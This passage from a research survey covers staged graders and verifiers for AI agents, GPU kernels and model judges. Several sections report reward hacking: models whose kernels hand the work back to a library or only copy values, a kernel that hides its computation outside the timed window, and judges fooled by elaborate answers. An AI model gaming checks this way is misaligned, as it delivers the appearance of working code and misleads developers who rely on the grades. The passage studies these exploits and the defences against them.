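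Sun and colleagues also tested the verifier on recordings, where it can inspect saved images and logs but not the machine. It makes up to three passes, looking for support in one direction and for contradictions in the other, and can stop after two if they agree on every mandatory requirement. Before these passes, a single call produces a quick verdict, which is used only if the passes don't settle the result, as happened on 23 percent of the recordings from the web benchmark WebArena. The quick verdict comes first, as in a coarse-then-fine gate, but it saves no work because it never ends the evaluation.

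Investigating improves accuracy more than repeating a quick judgment does. On OSReward, a collection of recordings with human labels, a judge that needs one call was right 82.2 percent of the time. Running it ten times raised this only to 83.5 percent, because repeated calls tend to make the same mistakes. The verifier, with its exploration limited to a matched budget, scored 86.4 percent, less than a point below its score without the limit. On the hardest recordings, ten quick calls scored 58.5 percent and the limited investigation scored 68.7 percent.

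The two systems also differ in whether they can check the same end state twice. On AndroidWorld, Sun and colleagues save a snapshot of the device when the agent finishes and run each check from it. Cui and colleagues consider this too slow and storage-intensive for virtual machines. The limit of one evaluation per attempt therefore seems to be partly due to time and storage constraints.

### When more checks give worse verdicts

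All of these verifiers can gather evidence that a quick judge didn't have. The benefit is less certain when a verifier uses more computation to judge the same screenshots. *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest comparison. It tested four methods on 1,409 recordings, all with the same judge model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and at most ten screenshots per attempt.

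DigiRL gets one verdict from the model. ZeroGUI collects about four answers and combines them. OS-Themis divides the attempt into milestones, checks them in order and reviews the results. AdaptRubric, which Xiong and colleagues propose, selects a general rubric for the type of task, adds up to two criteria for the particular request, and then makes one judgment. They call this "coarse-to-fine", but every attempt goes through all of these steps, so the coarse step never ends the evaluation early.

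| Method | Accuracy (%) | Model calls per attempt | Tokens per attempt | Seconds per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiRL | 78.7 | 1.0 | 16,600 | 1.46 |
| AdaptRubric | 84.0 | 3.0 | 19,100 | 1.56 |
| ZeroGUI | 83.3 | 4.0 | 71,100 | 2.20 |
| OS-Themis | 78.7 | 15.3 | 173,000 | 3.78 |

OS-Themis used more than twice as many tokens as ZeroGUI and was 4.6 points less accurate. It was no more accurate than DigiRL, which makes a single call. Based on the precision and recall figures, OS-Themis accepted about 89 of the 709 failed attempts, while ZeroGUI accepted about 108. But it rejected about 211 of the 700 successful ones, compared with ZeroGUI's 127. The additional checks prevented about 19 false passes but added about 84 false failures.

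Wrongful failures can accumulate over milestones, as they do over turns in DeepTravel. If an attempt had to pass five milestones, wrongly failing each one 7 percent of the time would be enough to reject 30 percent of good attempts, the share that OS-Themis rejected. Some milestones may also be unnecessary, since an agent can often reach the same result by another route.

A better judge model makes fewer of these mistakes. Xiong and colleagues repeated the accuracy comparison with eight judge models. OS-Themis was more accurate than ZeroGUI with two of them, scoring 89.7 percent to 85.0 with Qwen3.6-27B and leading narrowly with the largest Qwen3-VL model. ZeroGUI was ahead with the other six, including Gemini 3 Flash, and averaged 85.0 percent across all eight, compared with 82.7 for OS-Themis. Size alone doesn't explain which models do better with the milestone method, so developers would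 have to test it with the judge they intend to use.

The result also depends on how many screenshots each method gets. The original OS-Themis evaluation gave ZeroGUI only the last two. When Xiong and colleagues used that setting, ZeroGUI's average fell to 79.1 percent, which would put it behind OS-Themis. With ten screenshots instead of two, ZeroGUI recognised 85 percent of successes rather than 71 percent, while the share of its acceptances that were correct stayed at 85 percent. The ten-screenshot limit may have hurt OS-Themis's results, because a method that looks for milestones can use images from the whole attempt.

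Sun and colleagues also got mixed results in tests with Gemini 3 Flash. On the hardest OSReward recordings, OS-Themis scored 65.7 percent and the one-call judge scored 57.4 percent. The one-call judge scored higher on the full set (82.2 percent to 80.2) and on WebArena (79.6 percent to 75.4). Checking milestones seems to help on difficult cases but hurt on ordinary ones, where the one-call judge is usually right. That would be a reason to check milestones only when the one-call judge is unsure, but neither group tested this.

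A low false-pass rate doesn't make up for rejecting too much good work. Xiong and colleagues had each of four methods review up to seven attempts at a phone task and choose the first one it accepted. OS-Themis had the lowest false-pass rate, 10.8 percent, but its choices succeeded only 2.2 percentage points more often than random ones. ZeroGUI had a false-pass rate of 15.4 percent, and its choices succeeded 10.1 points more often than random ones.

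## Generated programs: compile, test, then measure speed

A generated program is easier to check than a finished desktop task because a grader can run it. The grader can't test a program that doesn't compile, and it has no reason to time one that gives wrong answers, since a program can be fast by skipping the work. Graders for code therefore usually compile the program, test its output and then measure its speed, rejecting it at the first step it fails. Compiling normally takes the least computation, so this order also tends to keep the total computation low.

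Much of this work concerns GPU kernels, which are small programs that perform an operation, such as a matrix multiplication, in parallel on a graphics processor. Kernels suit staged grading because an ordinary version of the same operation usually exists in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The grader can compare the two versions' outputs, then their speeds.

### A grader with three stages

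Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, trained OpenAI's GPT-5 to write kernels in Triton, a Python-based language for GPU code. Their grader takes a kernel and its PyTorch reference through three steps:

1. **Compilation.** If the kernel doesn't compile, the reward is 0.
2. **Correctness.** The grader runs both programs on the same test inputs. Every number in the kernel's output must be within 0.001 of the reference's. A larger difference on any input makes the reward 0.
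3. **Speed.** The grader runs each program three times to warm up and 100 times with a timer, then takes the median.

A correct kernel receives a reward of σ(1 + s − 1.8), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The speedup s is the runtime of the version produced by TorchInductor, PyTorch's own compiler, divided by the kernel's runtime. The reward is 0.55 for a kernel that matches TorchInductor and 0.77 for one that is twice as fast. A correct but extremely slow kernel still receives 0.31.

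This formula gives more weight to correctness than to speed, and training improved correctness more. When the model had one attempt at each of 264 benchmark problems, training raised the share of correct kernels from 43.7 to 77.0 percent and the share that beat TorchInductor from 14.8 to 21.8 percent. Tehrani and colleagues attribute the smaller gain in speed partly to the reward formula.

The gate saves much more computation on slow kernels. The reference programs in the training set took between a millisecond and a second to run. For a kernel of similar speed, the 103 runs that the gate can skip would take between a tenth of a second and almost two minutes. Separately, Tehrani and colleagues avoided 227.6 hours of repeated evaluation over three weeks by storing the results of kernels they had already graded.

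The fixed tolerance can pass bad kernels and fail good ones. If every correct output is below 0.001, a kernel that returns only zeros passes. If the outputs are around 20,000, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are almost 0.002 apart, so a single rounding difference is enough to fail a good kernel. *AMDKernelVault* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of about 100,000 kernels for AMD's processors, uses a tolerance that grows with the output. For kernels in AMD's HIP language, its default checker allows a difference of 0.0001 plus 0.01 percent of the reference value. That is about 2 for an output of 20,000 and about 0.0001 for an output close to zero.

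### Which stage rejects the most programs

*Recursive AI-Led Development of Frontier Industrial Coding Model* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports how many programs each stage stops. It describes iCoder, a 27-billion-parameter model that writes GPU kernels and circuit descriptions. An AI agent ran most of iCoder's development, following procedures that human experts wrote. The table compares iCoder with Qwen3.6-27B, the model it started from, on the benchmark KernelBench. Level 1 has 100 tasks with single operations, and level 2 has 100 with sequences of operations.

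| Model and level | Compiled | Correct | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, level 1 | 87 | 32 | 12 |
| iCoder, level 1 | 95 | 61 | 25 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, level 2 | 89 | 28 | 17 |
| iCoder, level 2 | 97 | 74 | 40 |

The compilation check rejects few of these programs. On level 1, it rejects 13 of the original model's 100 attempts, and 55 of the 87 that compile give wrong output. A grader that times only correct programs would skip timing 68 of the original model's attempts and 39 of iCoder's. As with other checks that reject early, the saving shrinks as the model improves.

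### AlphaEvolve's cascade

Stages can also test the same quality at increasing difficulty. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, searches for better programs by having language models propose changes to existing ones. An evaluator scores each new program, and the models build on the promising ones. The search doesn't update the language models' weights.

In the white paper *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) consider it feasible to spend about 100 compute-hours evaluating one program, so they offer an optional "evaluation cascade". A new program first runs on a small scale, to filter out faulty ones, and then on increasingly difficult sets of test cases. It advances only if its results on all earlier sets are "sufficiently promising", which the paper does not quantify. Novikov and colleagues used the cascade in their search for faster matrix multiplication, which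 found a way to multiply two 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications instead of 49.

A program that fails to compile is unusable, but one that does poorly on an easy test may still be good. For example, a method with a long setup may lose to simpler methods on small inputs and beat them on large ones. A strict threshold would reject it before the tests on which it does well. A lenient threshold can often still save compute. If a small run took one compute-hour and the full evaluation took 100, the small run would reduce total compute if it rejected more than 1 percent of candidates. Novikov and colleagues say that the cascade removes weak programs more quickly, but they don't quantify the saving.

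Google's current documentation for users describes a more definite arrangement. Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* divides the evaluation into three gates:

- **Validation** checks syntax and security without running the program's main logic. A failure ends the evaluation with a large flat penalty, such as minus one trillion.
- **Verification** runs unit and functional tests in an isolated environment. The score depends on how many tests the program passes.
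- **Evaluation** measures performance, such as speed or memory use, and applies to programs that are safe and correct.

Another page, Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns*, suggests a penalty of −10,000 or −100,000 for programs that fail validation. The exact number matters little if it is far below any real score, because AlphaEvolve ignores these programs. A program that fails some functional tests is still useful to the search, so the page recommends a score of 0.8 for one that passes four tests out of five, to mark it as nearly correct. Neither page gives a figure for the computation saved.

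### Correct output without the work

DeepTravel's fine check can catch a bad plan that passed the coarse check, but a speed test can't catch a wrongly accepted program because it doesn't measure correctness. It can even increase that program's reward, since programs that skip the work tend to be fast. Under the formula that Tehrani and colleagues use, a fake kernel that appeared five times as fast as TorchInductor would earn 0.985, compared with 0.55 for a correct kernel that matched TorchInductor's speed.

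Yang and colleagues saw such false passes in their first training pilot for kernels. The grader required correct output and the presence of a Triton kernel, and the model learned to provide both without doing the task. Some programs left the computation to the existing library and added a kernel that contributed nothing to the result. Others launched a kernel that only copied values.

The developers responded with an "eligibility gate". It checks that the kernel actually ran, and it looks for kernels that only copy and programs that hand the work back to the library. A program that fails any of these checks gets a reward of 0, even if its output is correct. Yang and colleagues rejected a reduced reward because it could still encourage the exploit. In group-relative training, for instance, a fake kernel with a reward of 0.3 would be above average in a group where all the genuine attempts earned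 0.2 or less.

Tehrani and colleagues use their own small gate for the same problem. A program first traces the code from its entry point and assigns a reward of 0 if the trace never reaches a custom kernel. Otherwise, GPT-5 looks for kernels that do nothing useful. The trace shows only that the code refers to a kernel, so a kernel that just copies its input would pass this first check, and GPT-5 would have to catch it.

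### When the eligibility gate rejects good programs

Yang and colleagues at first applied the same eligibility gate to every task, and it rejected valid KernelBench solutions that were faster. KernelBench lets a program replace some operations with custom kernels and leave the rest to PyTorch, but the gate counted the remaining PyTorch calls as an attempt to avoid the work. Yang and colleagues don't report what share of valid solutions it rejected.

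The detector correctly found that these programs handed part of the work to PyTorch, so a more accurate detector would not have solved the problem. The rule was wrong, because only some tasks require all the work to be done in custom kernels. The developers kept the other two checks for all kernel tasks and limited this one to tasks that forbid delegation.

Other false failures come from faults in the grading setup. While preparing circuit-design tasks for iCoder's training, Yang and colleagues found missing test files and mismatched simulator versions, which could make the grader fail before it reached the model's design. They now retry grading after any fault on a fixed list and, if that still gives no verdict, leave the attempt out of the group's average instead of giving it 0. Some circuit tests also ended early without reporting a result, and the grader passed them because there was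 no error message, so it now requires an explicit pass.

### Kernels that pass alone and fail in a larger system

A kernel that legitimately passes its tests may still work poorly in practice. *RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens. (This is a different group from the one that studied math checkers.) Its 31 tasks come from changes that developers made to PyTorch and to vLLM and SGLang, two systems for running language models. The benchmark first runs unit tests on each generated kernel, then puts the kernel into the full system and measures whether a language model that uses it still answers accurately and quickly. To succeed, a kernel must pass the unit tests, not lower accuracy, and reach at least 98 percent of the speed of the developers' version on both measures of response time.

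Averaged over five models, 43 percent of attempts passed all the unit tests, but only 19 percent met the full standard. If the unit tests were the whole evaluation, more than half of the accepted kernels would be false passes. About 30 percent of the kernels that didn't meet the full standard passed the tests. The problem was worse when a model had to write a new kernel instead of changing an existing one. Of those attempts, 20 percent passed the unit tests and 5 percent met the full standard.

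For example, one kernel added numbers in a different order from the developers' version and rounded them differently, which changed each result very slightly. The differences were within the tolerance of every unit test. But the language model used the kernel in dozens of layers and over thousands of steps, and the errors accumulated until the model's accuracy on a math benchmark fell. A stricter tolerance would not be a general solution, because the acceptable error depends on the system and may be smaller for a longer calculation.

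Speed measured in a small test harness may also not carry over to the full system. Huang and colleagues give a constructed example in which the real computation takes place outside the period that the harness measures, so the kernel appears very fast and still passes a later correctness check. In the full system, a separate program measures the time from request to response, which includes the hidden work. The study doesn't report how often models produced kernels like this. In its ordinary speed results, the language model produced output about 4 percent more slowly on average with kernels that passed all the unit tests than with the developers' version.

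### Credit for compiling

A chain of gates identifies the stage at which a program failed, and the reward can either use this information or ignore it. Tehrani and colleagues ignore it in the reward, giving 0 both to a kernel that doesn't compile and to one with a small numerical error. Yang and colleagues use it for kernels:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct and more than 1.05 times as fast as the baseline | 1.0 |
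| Correct | 0.5 |
| Compiles but gives wrong output | 0.2 |
| Doesn't compile | 0.05 |
| Fails the eligibility gate | 0 |

The small reward for code that doesn't compile places an honest failure above an exploit.

In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about partial credit. They trained QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, to write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's language for GPU code. When they rewarded kernels for compiling or running, the model focused on those steps and produced kernels that compiled but weren't necessarily correct. They give no figures for this effect. Their final reward is 0 for an incorrect kernel and 0.3 plus the speedup for a correct one.

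AMDKernelVault, by contrast, provides weak evidence for partial credit. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on their kernels, then used reinforcement learning with feedback from compilation, correctness tests and running time. The trained model was correct more often than the models they compared it with on three benchmarks, but it didn't lead on every measure of compilation. A model that had learned only to compile would lead on compilation but not on correctness. The evidence is weak because the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the compilation feedback from that of the rest of the training.

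The disagreement may come partly from how often the models succeeded at the start. Before training, only 11 percent of QwQ-32B's attempts on test tasks produced a correct kernel, even with eight rounds of revision. Just before iCoder's reinforcement learning began, the model solved 40 percent of KernelBench's level 1 tasks and 60 percent of its level 2 tasks on the first try. Its early training also emphasised tasks on which at least half of its attempts succeeded.

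In group-relative training, the success rate determines whether partial credit encourages or discourages a wrong kernel. Suppose a model makes eight attempts, with the rewards in the table above. If four kernels are correct but slow, two compile with wrong output and two don't compile, the average reward is 0.31. The two wrong kernels that compile earn 0.2, which is below average, so training makes them less likely. If no kernel is correct and two compile, the average is 0.09. The two that compile still earn 0.2, but this is now the highest reward in the group, so training makes them more likely.

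Keeping the partial reward small doesn't solve this. GRPO and the method used for iCoder both divide reward differences by the spread of rewards in the group, so in a group with no correct kernels, rewards of 0.2 and 0.05 produce practically the same update as rewards of 1 and 0. Compiling counts as a full success until the model starts to find correct solutions. This would explain why partial credit misled a model that seldom succeeded, but no experiment has tested this by varying only the starting success rate.

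The size of the partial reward matters more in a search that ranks programs. Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* recommends partial credit for AlphaEvolve, but warns that the search will optimize for the partial goal if its weight is too high. In its example, a program that plays matches is scored on the number it wins, plus a bonus of less than 1 for its share of the points. One more win always outweighs the bonus, so the bonus only affects the ranking of programs with the same number of wins. AlphaEvolve needs only one good program at the end, so an incorrect program that leads to a better one does no lasting harm, whereas in reinforcement learning, rewarding incorrect programs changes what the model writes later.

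Partial credit for an early stage also makes sense only if passing it indicates progress towards the goal. Yang and colleagues give a circuit design a reward of 1 if it is verified and 0 if it fails. They give no credit for compiling, because compiling doesn't indicate whether a circuit is closer to behaving as specified. This argument applies at least partly to kernels too, since most of the original model's incorrect kernels on KernelBench already compiled.

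Baronio and colleagues recognised that many incorrect kernels needed only a small correction to compile, and that giving them all 0 discouraged these along with the worthless ones. They let the model revise its kernel after seeing the grader's feedback. Each version receives its own score plus a share of the scores of later versions, 40 percent for the next and 16 percent for the one after that. If a kernel fails to compile but the next version is correct and as fast as PyTorch, the later version scores 1.3 and the failed one receives 0.52. An incorrect kernel that compiles still receives 0 if no later version is correct.

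They compared a model trained with this method to one trained on single attempts, allowing each 16 tries with eight rounds of revision at each test task. Both models found a correct kernel for 82 percent of tasks, but the average speedup over PyTorch was 1.10 with this method and 0.85 without it. Crediting a failed kernel for what it led to made the kernels faster but didn't increase the share of tasks solved. It also requires more grading, because every revision goes through the same chain of checks.

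## Model judges: a cheap judge first, a stronger one when confidence is low

Developers often ask a language model, instead of a human, which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, because no program can test this. The judge reads the request and both replies, then picks one. Stronger judges usually agree with people more often, but they cost more. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of 1,000 judgments at about $12 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 39 cents for the older GPT-4.1 mini.

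A developer can let the cheap judge settle the comparisons it is confident about and send the rest to a stronger judge. This is a two-way gate, because the cheap judge can decide in favour of either answer. The method works only if the cheap judge tends to have low confidence when it is wrong. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a version with a statistical guarantee of agreement with human preferences, but the system sometimes has to leave a comparison undecided to keep that guarantee.

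### Estimating confidence

The simplest measure of confidence is the probability the judge assigns to its own verdict. Jung and colleagues found that this probability was much too high. On AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot comparisons, GPT-4's confidence differed from its rate of agreement with people by an average of 22 percentage points.

Their alternative, "simulated annotators", prompts the judge five times. Each time, the judge sees five examples of one human annotator's preferences and predicts that person's choice in the new comparison. The system averages the five probabilities for each answer, picks the answer with the higher average, and uses that average as its confidence. Confidence is therefore low when the simulated annotators disagree. This reduced the gap on AlpacaEval to about 10 points.

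Imitating real people may explain little of the improvement. When Jung and colleagues gave the examples random labels, the gap was still only 11 points. Most of the improvement seems to come from changing the examples from prompt to prompt.

### Choosing the threshold

Jung and colleagues choose the confidence threshold with a *calibration set*, usually 500 comparisons that people have already labelled. The developer sets a maximum disagreement rate α, such as 10 percent, and a maximum probability δ that the procedure will choose a threshold that exceeds it. For a single judge, the procedure has three steps:

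1. Start with a very high threshold, such as 0.999, and take the calibration comparisons on which the judge's confidence is at least that high.
2. Count the verdicts that disagree with the human label and calculate an upper bound on the true disagreement rate. The bound comes from the binomial distribution and is too low with probability at most δ.
3. If the bound is no higher than α, lower the threshold slightly and repeat. Otherwise, stop and use the last threshold that passed.

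Suppose α and δ are both 10 percent and 200 comparisons are above the threshold. If 12 verdicts disagree with the human label, the observed rate is 6 percent and the bound is 8.8 percent, so the threshold passes. With 15 disagreements, the observed rate is 7.5 percent, but the bound is 10.5 percent and the threshold fails.

Statisticians call this *fixed sequence testing*. Because the order is fixed, the procedure can end on a bad threshold only if the highest bad threshold passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. If developers instead tested many thresholds and kept the most convenient one that passed, there would be many chances for a bad threshold to pass by luck.

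The full system uses Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges, in that order. The first judge's threshold is set on the whole calibration set, the second's on the comparisons where the first was not confident enough, and the third's on those where neither was. Each judge gets a third of δ, which keeps the total probability of a bad threshold at δ or less. A new comparison goes from judge to judge until one is confident enough. If none is, the system abstains.

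### What the guarantee covers

With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set, the resulting thresholds satisfy:

P(the verdict agrees with the human preference | the system gives a verdict) ≥ 1 − α

If several people labelled a comparison, the majority's choice counts as the human preference. The proof assumes that the calibration comparisons and the new ones are independent draws from the same distribution. The guarantee covers agreement with people, who may be wrong about which answer is correct. It also doesn't ensure any particular *coverage*, the share of comparisons that get a verdict, so a system that abstained on nearly everything could satisfy it.

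Jung and colleagues tested the system on three datasets, each with 1,000 random splits into calibration and test data and with δ at 10 percent:

| Dataset | Target agreement | Splits that met the target | Coverage | Share of verdicts from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries) | 90% | 90.8% | 55.7% | 43.5% |
| Chatbot Arena (chat) | 85% | 91.0% | 63.2% | 17.5% |
| Auto-J (chat, ties allowed) | 80% | 90.2% | 42.6% | 28.9% |

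Without abstaining, GPT-4 agreed with people on about 78 percent of the Chatbot Arena comparisons and 63 percent of those in Auto-J. When Jung and colleagues chose GPT-4's threshold using the observed disagreement rate instead of the upper bound, only 54 percent of the Chatbot Arena splits met the target.

The savings depend on the target and on the number of simulated annotators. On Chatbot Arena, with a target of 80 percent and one simulated annotator, the system cost 21.5 percent as much as running GPT-4 on every comparison, and it gave a verdict on 77.6 percent of them. With a target of 85 percent, it cost 65.5 percent as much and gave a verdict on 60.9 percent. At that higher target, each verdict cost about 8 percent more than one from GPT-4 alone, although the verdicts were more reliable. Abstentions are expensive because the system runs all three judges before it abstains.

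With five simulated annotators, the system cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once per comparison, and coverage rose only to 63.2 percent. Jung and colleagues report a saving of up to 40 percent at this target, but that is relative to prompting GPT-4 the same number of times.

### Newer judges and harder comparisons

Much stronger models have since replaced these judges, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the procedure can work with any judge. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) kept the cascade but replaced the simulated annotators with a learned estimate of confidence. On four datasets with a target of 85 percent, this version met the target more often. Trusting GPT-4 whenever its confidence was at least 85 percent never met the target on two of the datasets.

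Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, extended the method from two answers to as many as 20. With more candidates, the judge divides its probability among more answers, and they found that higher confidence no longer reliably meant better agreement with people. With ten candidates and a target of 81 percent, versions of the original method met the target in 48 to 79 percent of splits instead of the intended 90. Their own method first makes a shortlist that is likely to contain the human favourite, then chooses from it or abstains. It met the target in 90 to 97 percent of splits.

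The original method may not fail as badly as these figures suggest. In theory, an uninformative confidence score should make the threshold test stop early, which lowers coverage but doesn't break the guarantee. Some of the figures are also inconsistent. One version of the original method averaged 86 percent agreement, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points across splits. For any distribution with that mean and standard deviation, at most about 8 percent of splits could fall below 81 percent, but the paper reports that 21 percent missed the target.

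In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, the first judge is JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no text. It costs 4.4 cents per 1,000 judgments. Li, Miao and colleagues show it each pair in both orders, average the probabilities and send the pair to GPT-6 Astra if the confidence is below 0.9. GPT-6's verdict is final, so the system never abstains. They chose the threshold in advance using 96 labelled pairs, requiring accuracy on those pairs to be at most two points below GPT-6's. This practical rule has no formal guarantee.

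| Test pairs | JEV alone | GPT-6 alone | Cascade | Pairs sent to GPT-6 | Cost relative to GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 92.4% | 93.7% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 93.0% | 92.2% | 65% | 67% |

RewardBench contains mostly ordinary preferences, while JudgeBench requires the judge to work out which answer is correct, for example in math or programming. On RewardBench, the cascade did better than either judge alone because the two judges make mistakes on different pairs and JEV's confidence is usually low when it is wrong. JEV had low confidence much more often on JudgeBench, so the cascade saved less there.

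A cheap judge's confidence can also be low on almost every item. When *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested an open model as the first judge, the cascade sent between 92 and 100 percent of items to the strong judge. On three of the benchmarks, the strong judge decided every item, so the first judge only added a step.

### Errors concentrated in one kind of case

The guarantee in *Trust or Escalate* applies to the average over all accepted comparisons. Suppose the system accepts 1,000 comparisons and agrees with people on 95 percent of 900 ordinary ones but on only half of 100 medical ones. Overall agreement is 90.5 percent, which meets a 90 percent target even though the medical verdicts are no better than chance.

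Li, Miao and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they replaced JEV with the open model GPT-OSS 120B. With the threshold chosen by the same rule, the cascade scored 1.2 points higher than GPT-6 on RewardBench but 7.4 points lower on JudgeBench. Five-sixths of the pairs came from RewardBench, so the loss over all pairs was about a quarter of a point, well within the two-point tolerance.

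The weak cases may also share a feature that a model can learn to produce. On RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies how answers are written, JEV's confident verdicts were wrong 1.5 percent of the time when the better answer was more elaborate and 7.9 percent of the time when the worse answer was. A model trained on these verdicts could learn to write elaborate bad answers, and comparisons of its answers would then no longer resemble the calibration set.

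Developers can reduce the problem by choosing a separate threshold for each kind of case, but they then need labels for every kind and must know in advance which kinds matter. Li, Miao and colleagues tried this on two new sets of difficult comparisons, with 100 labelled pairs for each. They also used a stricter rule that required a pessimistic estimate of the accuracy loss to stay within two points. The cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2 percent, but it sent 74 percent of pairs to GPT-6 and saved only a quarter of the cost.

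### What abstentions leave out

People disagree more about the comparisons on which the system abstains, so abstaining is often reasonable. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human opinions on each of 600 Chatbot Arena comparisons. On average, 90 percent of annotators sided with the majority when the system decided, compared with 82 percent when it abstained.

But leaving these cases out can change the result of an evaluation. Suppose a developer compares models A and B on 1,000 requests and the system gives a verdict on 600. A wins 330 of those, or 55 percent, and looks like the better model. If people would prefer A on only 140 of the other 400, A wins 47 percent overall and B is better. The guarantee could still hold in this example, because it covers only the comparisons the system decides. Sending a random sample of the undecided comparisons to human annotators would reveal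 the difference.

A stricter target makes the problem worse because it leaves out more comparisons. In another test on Chatbot Arena, raising the target from 75 to 90 percent lowered coverage from 91 to 32 percent. Jung and colleagues designed this test to see what happens when new cases differ from the calibration set, so they calibrated on answers from some chatbots and tested on answers from others. At least 90 percent of splits still met each target. This is encouraging, but the change was fairly mild because both sets of answers came from the same platform.

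### Judging a shortened trajectory

A judge can also be confident because its input doesn't show the problem. Agent trajectories are often long, and a verifier may receive a version that hides some steps. *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (Sheshanarayana and Goli, 2026) tested how hiding steps affects verdicts on about 2,200 cases from four benchmarks, using seven models as verifiers.

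They shortened the same finished trajectories in three ways. They merged several tool calls into one high-level action, hid a block of steps as if another agent had done the work, or replaced the earlier history with a marker. They also compared four verification procedures. The table shows what percentage of the verdicts that were correct on full trajectories became wrong or disappeared when the verifier saw the shortened version.

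| Procedure | Tool calls merged | Work delegated | Earlier history removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a verdict directly | 16.4 | 17.3 | 14.1 |
| Abstain if the visible evidence is insufficient | 34.5 | 34.0 | 18.7 |
| Request hidden details if necessary | 25.0 | 23.6 | 18.2 |
| Review the evidence a second time | 49.3 | 50.2 | 30.7 |
| All procedures | 31.0 | 30.9 | 20.3 |

The direct procedure lost the fewest verdicts, but nearly all its losses were wrong verdicts. With the second review, most losses were abstentions, which do less harm if a fuller check follows. The second review received no new evidence, and it did more harm than good on shortened trajectories. It undid 28.5 percent of the verdicts that were correct after the first review and corrected only 8.7 percent of the rest.

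The procedure that could request hidden details is the closest to a coarse-then-fine gate. It requested them in 37 percent of cases overall, including 43 percent when tool calls were merged, 45 percent when work was delegated and 24 percent when earlier history was missing. Sheshanarayana and Goli don't report whether it requested details in the cases that needed them. It probably missed some of those cases. When tool calls were merged, it gave wrong verdicts on 17.5 percent of the cases it had previously judged correctly, slightly more than the direct procedure, though some of these errors may have come after a request.

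The hidden details usually contained what the verifiers needed. Across all four procedures, restoring them recovered 85.5 percent of the lost verdicts. But part of this recovery reflects unstable verdicts, because in a smaller test with two models, asking again with the same shortened trajectory recovered 23 to 33 percent.

Shortened trajectories mainly led to false passes. On the two benchmarks with clear positive and negative labels, the direct procedure accepted 41 percent of the bad attempts it had previously rejected, and rejected only 7 percent of the good ones it had previously accepted. Accepting an attempt early from a shortened trajectory is therefore risky. VAGEN can do this when it judges a screen-operating agent from a summary and the last screenshot. Using a shortened trajectory only to reject attempts early is safer, because the full record of every attempt that passes is still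 checked.

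## Coding agents: deciding early which runs and steps deserve a full check

Judging a coding agent's attempt before it finishes can save compute, because finishing the run and executing its tests often take much of the total. The model may reread a growing history at every step, so late steps tend to take more compute. Failing runs also tend to be longer than successful ones, as Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) note in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*. (This is a different group from the one that trained the VeriCUA judge.) The staged tests in the section on generated programs start only when the code is complete, whereas the coarse check here is applied to an unfinished trajectory. The full check is the rest of the run plus the final tests.

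### Choosing which steps to check

In *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026), an agent proposes several next actions, such as opening a file or running a test, and a verifier picks which one to execute. In a first trial on SWE-bench Verified, MiniMax-M2.7 was both agent and verifier and compared three actions at every step. The share of solved tasks rose from 75.5 to 76.2 percent, and the cost rose to 2.16 times that of the agent alone. Runs became shorter, so generating the extra actions added only 15 percent to the cost. The rest of the increase came from using such a large model to judge the actions.

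The trial also suggested that the choice of steps to check matters more than their number. With five candidate actions, the agent solved 75.0 percent of tasks with checks on every fifth step, and 76.6 percent with checks only on the steps where it was wrapping up, which made up 4 percent of the total. Each figure comes from a single run through the benchmark, so the difference could be chance.

Zou and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to choose the steps. It scores the agent's proposed action from 0 to 1, and the agent executes the action if the score reaches a threshold. Otherwise the agent generates two alternatives, the small model scores all three candidates, and the agent executes the best one. In this appeal gate for single actions, a mistaken rejection does little harm because the original action is still a candidate, but a bad action with a high score is executed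 without further checking.

The training data came from 500 successful runs by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. At each step, weaker and stronger models proposed alternative actions, which the researchers executed. GPT-5.6 scored the actions after seeing their results, and the small model learned to predict those scores without seeing the results. The most accurate version of the small model writes a rubric for each action before scoring it.

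| Actions compared (MiniMax-M2.7 as agent) | Tasks solved (%) | Steps checked (%) | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Every step, MiniMax chooses | 75.3 | 100 | 3.35 |
| Every step, untrained small model chooses | 76.4 | 100 | 2.26 |
| Gated, untrained small model | 76.9 | 12.6 | 1.20 |
| Gated, trained to give a score only | 76.9 | 0.45 | 1.05 |
| Gated, trained to write a rubric first | 77.2 | 3.4 | 1.09 |

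With the best gate, which checked one or two steps per run, the agent solved about nine more tasks out of 500 than it did alone. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose actions were not in the training data, the gate raised the share of solved tasks from 72.6 to 74.3 percent at 1.13 times the cost. In the main experiment, checking every step with MiniMax no longer helped.

The gains are small compared with the variation in the results, which was ±1.4 points for MiniMax alone. Training the small model mostly made checks rarer and barely raised the number of solved tasks. The cost figures also leave out the small model, although it scores an action at every step.

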